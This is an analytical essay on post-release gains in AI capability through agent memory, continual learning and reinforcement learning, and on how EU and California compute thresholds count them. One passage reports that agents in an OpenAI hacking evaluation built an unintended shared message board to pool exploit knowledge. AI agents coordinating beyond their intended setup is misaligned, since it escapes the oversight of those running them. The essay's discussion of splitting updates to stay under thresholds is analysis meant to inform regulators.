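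Philip and colleagues tested stored memory on a mix of related and unrelated jobs, as found in real work. They shuffled the six tasks from Continual Learning Bench together with 97 customer-service conversations for a bank, making 398 problems. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both newer than those in the original test. When all the problems shared one history, the average gain across four models was only 1.5% of the possible improvement. Opus 5 did slightly worse with the shared history than with no memory.

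The team then added a router, a language model that reads each new problem and selects which group of past experience to use. It can also start a new group and choose one of five memory methods for it. This raised the average gain to 28%, at about a third of the cost of the shared history. The router had no information about which task each problem came from, yet for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it did almost as well as a fixed arrangement that used this information. The models were the same in both conditions, so the whole difference comes from better organization of the memory.

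*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in code repair. The system tests each proposed skill before storing it, and retrieves it only for the same family of tasks. Restricting retrieval raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with the same skills proposed and accepted. Over 27 sequences in random order, the system beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and one that used every skill for every task by 0.063, so using every skill was slightly worse than never updating the memory.

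Memory usually helps. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays with various memory systems. For every model, the agent software scored higher with each memory system than without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the one already built into the software lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### The saxophone argument

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI systems cannot do whole jobs as well as people if all they can pass on between sessions is text files. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first tries to play, writes down what she learned and leaves. Each student after her reads the notes before trying, then adds to them. Patel argues that however long this goes on, no text will enable a student to play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain. He thinks the same is true of many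 skills that AI systems will need at work.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts, and the agent has to know what happens when any two of them combine. There are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. The agent's memory contains the answers for *n* of them, and for any other pair the frozen model can work out the answer with an accuracy of at most *a*. Its overall accuracy is then at most

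*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*)*a*.

With 20 concepts there are 190 pairs, and if *a* is 50%, the agent needs 152 stored answers to reach 90% accuracy. With 40 concepts there are 780 pairs and it needs 624, so doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the number of stored answers needed. A model that learns the underlying rule in its weights may need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is rather than on the number of pairs.

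This result depends heavily on *a*. If the model can infer the rule from the examples in its input, it can also answer for pairs it has never seen, and the limit no longer applies. Xu and colleagues accept this and expect their condition to hold mainly in specialized fields that the model's original training barely covered. They have not compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power. As models get better at inferring rules from examples, the theorem will apply to fewer cases.

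*Continual Learning Bench* cannot settle the matter because its first tests included no method that updates weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares text-based and weight-based methods under one procedure, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. GEPA, a text-based method, repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best. When the model had to learn tool use, then finance, then biology, GEPA greatly improved its answers about finance but lost almost all of that improvement during the biology stage. The best weight-based method, in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher, left the model at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

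The ranking of the methods changed when the model had to learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. GEPA learned the new facts best, although its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight-based method that had previously done best had a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. In another test, a larger Qwen model had to carry out chains of three linked actions in a simulated Gmail account. A playbook of advice from earlier attempts raised its success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%.

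The paper concludes that text-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This only partly supports Patel, because both text methods carried forward a single set of instructions or advice, so new text about biology could displace earlier text about finance. An operator could keep the two sets in separate files and load the relevant one, much as Philip and colleagues' router does. A model's weights are harder to divide this way.

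Better evidence for Patel comes from experiments in which a model keeps rewriting its own notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so repeated rewriting must have caused the loss.

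Newer models did better but showed the same pattern. An agent using GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. Over 400 steps of managing its own memory, its score peaked at 80%, then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the score rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the experience given to agents to see whether the agents' decisions changed too. Agents consistently relied on raw records of past attempts but often ignored or misread condensed lessons, even when they had no other experience to use.

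An agent, however, can pass on much more than a summary. It can store the complete record of what happened, which Zhang and colleagues found worked about as well as the condensed lessons they tested. It can also store a working program that a later session can run without learning to write it, and a saxophone student has nothing equivalent to pass on. The students in the example are also complete beginners, whereas a language model already knows how to program, search and write before it reads any stored notes. It is more like an experienced musician who reads about an unfamiliar band's repertoire before joining it for one evening.

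Moving experience into the weights does not guarantee steady progress either. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* that when existing methods did this repeatedly, the model's abilities progressively collapsed instead of building on each other.

Patel is probably right about skills that are hard to describe and new to the model. None of these benchmarks shows stored text giving a model an ability comparable to playing an instrument. They mostly test knowledge of a particular setting, such as how a database labels its columns, which text is well suited to recording. But much of what a new employee has to learn is also knowledge of this kind, so agents could become considerably more useful at work without any change to their weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* goes further and argues that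 continual learning does not strictly require weight updates. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* is closer to Patel's position and argues that some learning probably does require them, because models poorly handle large amounts of interrelated information in their input.

### What makes memory different for a regulator

Using a memory adds nothing to training compute, so an agent can improve indefinitely without approaching a compute threshold. This kind of improvement also costs far less than training. In *Continual Learning Bench*, it cost about $8 to $63 for an agent to work through a sequence of problems and build up its memory. A regulator could not find this activity by looking for large clusters of chips or unusual spending.

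An inspector can read a memory that consists of text or code, and could compare copies from two dates to see exactly what the agent had added. Nobody can do this by looking at two sets of weights. Some systems instead save the model's internal numerical states, which are hard to interpret. Even when the memory is plain text, Zhao and colleagues' results mean that an inspector cannot assume the agent will follow a lesson just because it is stored there. Reading the memory can help the inspector decide what to test, but the agent still needs testing with that memory in place.

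Information is also easier to delete from stored memory than from weights, but removing a record may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write a general lesson or a program. The operator then needs to know which entries came from which records, and tracking this takes more work as the store grows.

Copying a text memory takes moments and requires no training, so one agent's experience can quickly reach thousands of others. It can also reach models from other developers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, three Qwen models used notes that OpenAI's models had written. A rule that applies to a model's developer could therefore fail to cover an improvement that comes from another source's text file.

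Sharing can also give a group of agents abilities that none of them has alone. Philip and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability in which separate agents created a shared message board that nobody had intended. The agents used it to pass on what they had learned about exploiting software vulnerabilities, and achieved things that no individual agent could have. Philip and colleagues recommend assessing the combined system, including its shared memory, as well as the models in it.

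## How large gains after release can become

A single update to Composer or a new entry in an agent's memory usually brings a small gain. To judge whether many such gains could add up to the gain from a new model, researchers need a common unit. They usually use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a system with a new technique performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

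### Calculating a compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the gain from a new technique by first scoring a model trained with compute *C*, with and without the technique. They then estimate *C*′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

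One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and the fine-tuning added only about 0.1%. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. So

gain > (3.1 × 10²³) ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

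This estimate is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3. It is also rough because the two models came from different families. A similar comparison on question answering supports only a gain above 7, and the tools made no significant difference on translation.

Davidson and colleagues also looked at precursors of stored memory and self-produced training data. Giving a model a searchable store of text improved its next-word prediction on one test as much as a 43-fold increase in training compute would have, but had almost no effect on two other tests. Another model wrote programming puzzles, solved them and trained on the solutions that ran correctly. This improved its results on a coding test as much as a more than 22-fold increase in training compute would have, and used about 0.04% of the original training compute.

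It is easy to read too much into these figures. More training compute tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas giving it a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A very high figure may mean only that extra training compute does little for that task. The measure has no meaning for tasks that no ordinary model can do. The gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, and points out that a technique which helps large models more will seem to improve over the years just because models have grown.

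Whether small gains add up to a large one depends mainly on how quickly they shrink. Suppose each update improves the model as much as 1% more training compute would. If the gains keep multiplying at that rate, 232 updates are equivalent to ten times the training compute, which would take about seven weeks at Cursor's pace. But if each gain is 1% smaller than the one before, the total never exceeds a factor of about 2.7. The first few updates would be too similar in the two cases to show which one applies.

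Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when developers combine several techniques for the same task, but they had too little data to study it. Their best example of combined techniques is AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, whose developers added six techniques one at a time. The share of problems solved started at 6.7% and went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the additions lowered the score slightly, and the one that raised it from 6.8% to 10.6% supplied more than two-thirds of the overall rise. Together, the six techniques improved performance as much as a little more than a sixfold increase in compute would have.

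### A large gain from a small addition

A more recent case is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of the compute that had gone into GPT-4o's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On hard problems from school mathematics competitions, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Using that extra compute for more pre-training instead would hardly have changed the scores.

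Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) converts this into a compute-equivalent gain. It fits a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute such models would have needed to match o1's score. For GPQA Diamond, the estimate is about nine times what GPT-4o used. Estimates for other tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so on these tests an extra stage that used relatively little compute raised scores about as much as a new generation of model would.

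The gains were largest in subjects like mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken.

OpenAI carried out the extra training as a planned stage before release and released the result as a new model with its own name, so none of this was learning in use. The company could also choose tasks with known answers and let the model attempt them many times, which isn't possible when a system learns from live users. Part of the improvement came from letting the model think for longer, not from training. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to each. The case therefore gives no indication of how fast a deployed system would improve.

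Later training stages can substitute for a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller total to OpenAI's decision to focus on training after pre-training. Epoch AI expected the reduction to be temporary. In 2025, the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and at that rate it would soon stop being a small addition to the total.

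### Gains from outside the model

Some improvements need no further training by the model's developer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls them "non-model gains" and sorts them by source.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model answers. With a method for combining many attempts, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, including tools, detailed instructions, teams of agents and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

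Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, government expertise or special hardware. Outsiders can hardly measure this gain because the owners keep these assets secret. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues' survey as evidence that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in compute, but this evidence is weak. For a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues extrapolate a gain equivalent to 1,700 times the compute on one mathematics test, but they warn that some of their extrapolations look implausibly high. Comparing actual models supports only a gain of more than 67 times.

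Goemans and colleagues discuss continual learning separately, as a possible future source of gains alongside robotics and the combined effects of very widespread use. They say it typically requires changing the weights, and that today's language models are largely static because of forgetting. Gains from the text memories that agents already use would therefore mostly count as systems gains. Composer's live updates fit the definition of continual learning, but they are also fine-tuning for a fairly narrow use, so the boundary between the two is blurred. Goemans and colleagues do not estimate how large the gains from continual learning could be.

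### Does the base model set a ceiling?

A sceptic can accept all these examples and still argue that improvements after pre-training only bring out abilities the model already has. On this view, gains after release will level off, and a regulator who watches the large training runs will miss little.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pre-training compute predicts the best scores that developers reach through any later training. The study used about 7,000 models and estimated, for each level of compute, the score that only the top 2% exceed. It then checked whether newer models stayed within that boundary. On four of six benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of the expected share, despite new training methods introduced in the meantime.

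Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion weights, the estimated boundary on hard competition problems rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it reached only 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. Later training evidently adds much more to reasoning than to knowledge. The boundary describes only the methods developers were using. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that a new kind of training could raise it. Learning from months of real work might be one such kind.

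The software around a model may matter less than the software's makers suggest. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial coding tools with METR's own agent software, which METR has not tuned to any particular company's models. It compares them by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code nor GPT-5 in Codex did significantly better than the same model in METR's software. All of these programs let the model act and see the results, so the comparison measures the effect of different designs but not the gain from having tools at all. It also doesn't measure gains from accumulated experience of the work, because the agents started with none.

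Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning, the method behind both o1 and Cursor's loop. To test whether its gains have a ceiling, they give the base model many attempts at each problem. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model can, training has made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the methods of the time stayed within the base model's limits. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong, but the version from before this training also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

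*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why this happens. Training reinforces successful attempts, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A developer can get around this by having the model build up to hard problems through easier successes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model with 4 billion weights failed every puzzle of one type, even with 128 attempts at each, then solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages. Training can therefore exceed the ceiling, at least for narrow tasks when the sequence of training is well designed.

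Even a firm ceiling would leave room for large practical changes. A model that finds the right answer once in 64 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right, but training can make it find that answer reliably. Goemans and colleagues reply to the objection with a similar argument. They say that as cheap improvements raise what ordinary users can get from a model, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best base models. The important question for safety is whether the ceiling lies below the level of ability that causes concern, and none of these studies tested that.

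### Many small fine-tunes or one large one

Baseten makes a related argument that there is little practical difference between fine-tuning a model ten times, on 100,000 examples each time, and fine-tuning it once on a million. It limits this claim to narrow, well-defined tasks such as summarising documents, and offers no experiment to support it.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come close to testing it in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on seven kinds of questions about images, either one after another or all together.

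| Training | Average on the seven tasks | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.5% | 47.5% |
| Supervised, all tasks together | 62.9% | 33.2% |
| Supervised, one task after another | 54.0% | 30.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, one task after another | 60.0% | 48.3% |

Seven small rounds of reinforcement learning achieved nearly four-fifths of the gain from the single supervised run and preserved the general knowledge that the single run damaged. With supervised training, splitting the work into small rounds lost about two-thirds of the gain. Lai and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on all seven tasks together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of splitting the training from the effect of changing the method. Results also varied widely between tasks. On questions about pathology images, the sequence of small rounds scored 41.3% and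 the combined run 61.6%, while on geometry the sequence scored much higher than the combined run.

The result may not hold when the tasks change abruptly. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) also found that training a model on one task at a time with reinforcement learning caused little forgetting for most of the sequence, but pronounced forgetting in the later stages, when the tasks shifted strongly.

If small rounds do add up to one large round, sceptics can say that frequent updating creates nothing an ordinary retraining could not. But a developer could then also spread a substantial improvement over many updates, none of which would look important.

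### Use that feeds improvement

Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposing view that use itself becomes a source of progress. Once models can retain what they learn from their work, he expects a feedback loop in which the best model attracts the most users and the hardest tasks, their feedback makes it better, and the improvement attracts more use. A lead would then widen by itself. Patel also expects customers to become harder to lose, because switching models would be like replacing an employee who has months of experience with the organisation. Because of this loop, he predicts that laboratories will feel pressure to release their strongest models early.

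This is a prediction, and the evidence covers only parts of the loop. Cursor's A/B tests show that users' reactions can improve a specialised product a little. Meta's successive chat models show that better versions get more use, but Meta relied mainly on paid annotators for its rewards, so the extra use did not drive the improvement. No public study measures how a general-purpose model's abilities grow with the amount of feedback it receives. If the thousandth session on a type of task teaches the model much less than the tenth, a smaller competitor could stay close behind.

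The research on ceilings gives Patel some indirect support. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* suggests that training may stay within the base model's limits because the model never has long exchanges with an environment that could give it new experience. Real work provides such exchanges, and it includes tasks of every difficulty, which could help a model progress from easier problems to harder ones. But most of that work has no reliable check on the result, and the clearest gains from reinforcement learning have been in subjects where results can be checked reliably.

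The pressure to release early also depends on customers' use being much more valuable for learning than a laboratory's own. Anthropic used Mythos internally for months, and a model that learned from use could have learned from the company's staff in that time. Staff use is smaller and less varied than public use, but it includes AI research, which a laboratory may most want its models to improve at.

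No one appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for a general-purpose system that has learned from months of real use. A developer could estimate one by keeping the checkpoint it released and testing both it and the current system on the same new tasks, with the current system's memory on and then off. The developer could then convert the difference in scores into training compute, using the curve that relates compute to performance in its earlier models. Outsiders generally cannot do this because they have neither the old checkpoint nor the developer's compute figures.

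## What compute thresholds count and what they leave out

A regulator can count the computation used to improve a system without knowing how much the system improved. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, both base thresholds on cumulative training compute, the total used in the original training run and later changes. How much small updates matter under these laws depends on what counts toward that total, how close the model already is to the threshold, and who makes the updates.

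### The European Union's count

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 51(2) presumes that a model is this capable once the total computation used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

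The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's total compute. As a general rule, developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates its weights. The guidelines also treat anything the same developer does to the model after its large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life, so the total keeps growing as long as the developer keeps training it.

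Paragraph 31 of the guidelines applies this to models that start below the threshold. A developer should estimate the total before pre-training begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above 10²⁵. If it is below, the developer should monitor actual and expected computation throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total reaches or is going to reach the threshold. A company that updates its model every few hours would have to keep a running total.

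The Act itself is less clear about training after release. Article 51(2), the binding provision, sets no time limit on the count. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the total "includes" activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A developer could argue from this that the count stops on release day, though "includes" does not rule out later training.

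The developer's argument also applies poorly to a system that is updated while in use, because each new checkpoint is trained before it goes into service. If every checkpoint is a separate model, all the training behind it came before its deployment. If they are all one model, as the Commission holds, the developer has to show that "deployment" refers only to the first release. The Commission's reading is more natural, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

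An annex to the guidelines lists what belongs in the total:

| Computation | Counted towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly available | No |
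| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research that helps only through what the staff learn from it | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose knowledge is passed on to this one | No |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No |

The exclusion of parent models matters most for gradual improvement. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate a parent model, usually a larger one, so the new model gains abilities from computation that isn't included in its own total. A developer could keep improving a parent model privately and pass the gains to a public model every few weeks. The developer would have to count the computation used to train each new model and to generate any private training data, but not the computation used to train the parent.

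Duties may still apply to a parent model in its own right. If the developer sells access to it, it is a separate model with its own compute total. The Commission also considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to providing a product to others, which might cover some unreleased parent models.

Counting the parent model's training compute as well would create a different problem because, as Erben and colleagues point out, it is exceptionally difficult to work out how much of one model's compute contributes to better training data for another. If a company trained a small model on a few thousand answers from a very large one, adding all of the large model's training compute would make the small model look far more powerful than it is.

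### California's count

SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. Because the law explicitly includes later training, developers have less room than in Europe to argue that the count ends at release.

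The phrase "other material modifications" suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are material by definition. A company might still argue that an update made every five hours is too small to be material and so adds nothing to the total. On that reading, any developer could stay below the threshold by dividing its later training into small enough pieces.

The California Legislature knew that the high compute threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) would leave some models out. It found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation might then be needed.

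### When another company changes the model

Many companies build on a model that somebody else made, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when such a company, called a downstream modifier, becomes legally responsible for the result.

Under the Commission's approach, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the changed model, and so responsible for it under the Act, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction, not a fixed amount, because training a larger model on the same quantity of data takes more compute.

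If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other models, it is a third of 10²³, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model general-purpose.

Most modifiers who cross the line only have to document their changes and the new training data, and comply with copyright rules for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and most fine-tuning falls below the line.

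One third is a high threshold given how much a small amount of training can achieve. If a separate company had turned GPT-4o into o1, it would probably have used less than 10% extra computation, well below the threshold. The Commission describes the test as "primarily forward-looking" and may change it. For now, it treats very large additions of computation as significant and judges small additions with large effects case by case.

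The guidelines do not settle whether the computation used for a series of small modifications should be added up. They refer to the computation used for "the modification", in the singular, which favours assessing each one separately. That reading is simple for small firms to apply, and the Commission wants to protect them from unnecessary duties. But a company making thousands of tiny updates would then never reach the one-third threshold, however much computation it used overall.

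Adding up the computation used in successive updates fits the purpose of the test better. The Commission expects a single modification that reaches the threshold to change the model significantly, and a thousand smaller updates that together use the same amount of computation could change it just as much. The Commission already adds up all the computation the original developer uses on its own model, and there is no obvious reason to treat another company's repeated changes differently.

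Changes to a model are harder to add up when several companies make them. Suppose one firm trains a model with an extra 20% of the original computation and passes it to a second firm, which adds another 20%. The model has received 40% more training, but neither firm has used a third of the original amount. The second firm may not know how much training the first one did. Holding it responsible for both changes could be unfair, but no one is responsible for the combined result unless someone adds them up.

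### An illustration of small updates adding up

The following figures are invented, but they are plausible for a loop like Cursor's. The Commission estimates a language model's training compute, *C*, with the same rule of thumb as Erben and colleagues:

*C* ≈ 6*PD*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The Commission offers this formula for dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Many large models are sparse and use only some of their weights for each token. For these, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active weights.

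Suppose a model has 32 billion active weights, and each update trains it on 5 billion tokens. One update then takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

With an update every five hours, there are about 1,750 a year, which together use about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original training run took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the updates reach the various lines as follows, provided that they are added up:

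| Line | Additional FLOP needed | Number of updates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the original run (EU, downstream modifier) | 2 × 10²⁴ | About 2,100 | 1.2 years |
| 10²⁵ in total (EU, systemic risk) | 4 × 10²⁴ | About 4,200 | 2.4 years |
| 10²⁶ in total (California) | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | About 98,000 | 56 years |

An EU rule can catch a product that improves gradually, but only after a long time and only if the model starts fairly close to the threshold. When this model reaches 10²⁵, its total training compute will have grown by two-thirds. Its abilities may have grown much more or much less, because total compute does not measure how effective the training was.

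The two EU thresholds also depend on each other. If a downstream modifier runs the loop and the Commission assesses each update separately, the modifier never becomes the provider of the changed model. The model could then pass 10²⁵ FLOP without it being clear who has to notify the Commission. If the Commission adds the updates together, the modifier becomes the provider after 1.2 years and is already responsible when the total reaches 10²⁵ FLOP.

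If the modifier does not know how much computation went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10²³ FLOP, because this model starts without systemic risk. The modifier would reach that threshold after only about 35 updates, or roughly a week, and could therefore become responsible more than a year earlier than one who knows or can estimate the original computation.

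An original developer running the same loop would have to decide when to notify the Commission. The duty begins when the developer knows that the total will reach the threshold, and simple arithmetic puts that date more than two years ahead. But the developer could slow the loop or replace the model before then. Erben and colleagues note that continuous training, unlike a large run, has no single moment beforehand when a company commits its resources. They suggest requiring notification when a developer commits to a training programme it projects will cross the threshold within a defined period.

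Measurement error is also large compared with the updates. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. For an original run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than a full year of updates. A regulator probably could not tell from the total alone whether the loop had run for one year or two, and would have to ask for records of the updates.

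Separate versions for each customer would take even longer to reach a threshold. If the developer divides the same yearly computation equally among 100 customers, each with its own copy of the weights, each copy needs about 240 years of updates to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer later merges the copies, the computation used to train all of them counts towards the merged model.

Updates to the largest models count toward their compute totals but don't move them across a threshold. Grok-3 is already above both the EU and the California thresholds, and there is no higher one. Another 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would add less than 0.4% to its total. The important question for such a model is whether its developer has continuing duties. In the EU it does, because the Commission expects developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life.

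### Pressure to raise the EU threshold

Several governments and experts want the EU to raise its threshold, mainly because so many models now exceed it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for an increase to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission can make the change itself, without a new law. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced models rather than older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

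In late 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to an update. In July, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists changes including later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without consent, but no new compute threshold.

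Raising the threshold would make sense for identifying the leading developers, but it would almost eliminate the effect of counting small updates. In the illustration, raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP increases the time a model takes to reach it through small updates from 2.4 years to 56. A regulator that wanted a short list of models but also wanted to detect some gradual change would need a second trigger for models below the new threshold.

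### Computation spent serving users

The illustration includes only the computation used to train the model. But in a loop like Cursor's, the model also uses computation to write the answers it later trains on. Should the developer count that computation too?

The Commission's rule on synthetic data suggests that the computation used to answer users should count if the developer later trains on those answers. A developer that trains on private, model-generated data has to count the computation used to generate all of it, including what it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, but counts all 100 because it needed them all to find those ten. A model's answers to users are also private, machine-generated text, and the developer also selects from them. The users' own messages are not synthetic, although the model uses computation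 to read them.

Erben and colleagues propose a different test that leads to a similar result. They would count computation that produces training material tied to the model's current state, but not data that other developers could reuse. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took more than 500 times as much computation as training on it, so a count that left out the games would have missed nearly all the computation behind the program's skill. A live training loop also depends on fresh output from the current checkpoint.

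The main argument against counting this computation is that the company would have used it anyway to serve its customers, whereas Recital 111 refers to activities *intended* to enhance the model. Counting it would also make the total depend on the product's popularity. Two developers could train on the same amount of data, and the one with more customers might cross the threshold first only because it had more sessions to choose from.

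Counting the computation used to generate training data can make a large difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, compared with six for training on it. If the model in the illustration generated all the tokens it trained on, counting this would raise the yearly total by a third, from 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it generated ten tokens for every one the developer kept, the yearly total would be 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model would reach 10²⁵ in under seven months instead of 2.4 years.

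The Commission's annex does not mention data from live use. A workable approach would count the compute used for sessions that the developer trains on and leave out sessions that it never considered for training. This would stop a developer from leaving data-generation compute out of its total by running it through its product, without treating every customer request as training. The question arises only for the systemic-risk threshold. For models below it, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, so the compute used to answer users would not count towards the one-third test.

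### Gains that add nothing to the total

Compute thresholds do not count stored memory, better tools, longer reasoning or repeated attempts at a problem. Erben and colleagues propose a framework that deliberately excludes gains from techniques that do not change the model's weights.

They defend this choice for groups of models that work together. They argue that combining models usually makes better use of abilities the individual models already have, so a group is unlikely to become highly capable if none of its members is. The hacking agents that shared a message board in OpenAI's evaluation are a counterexample to the general assumption.

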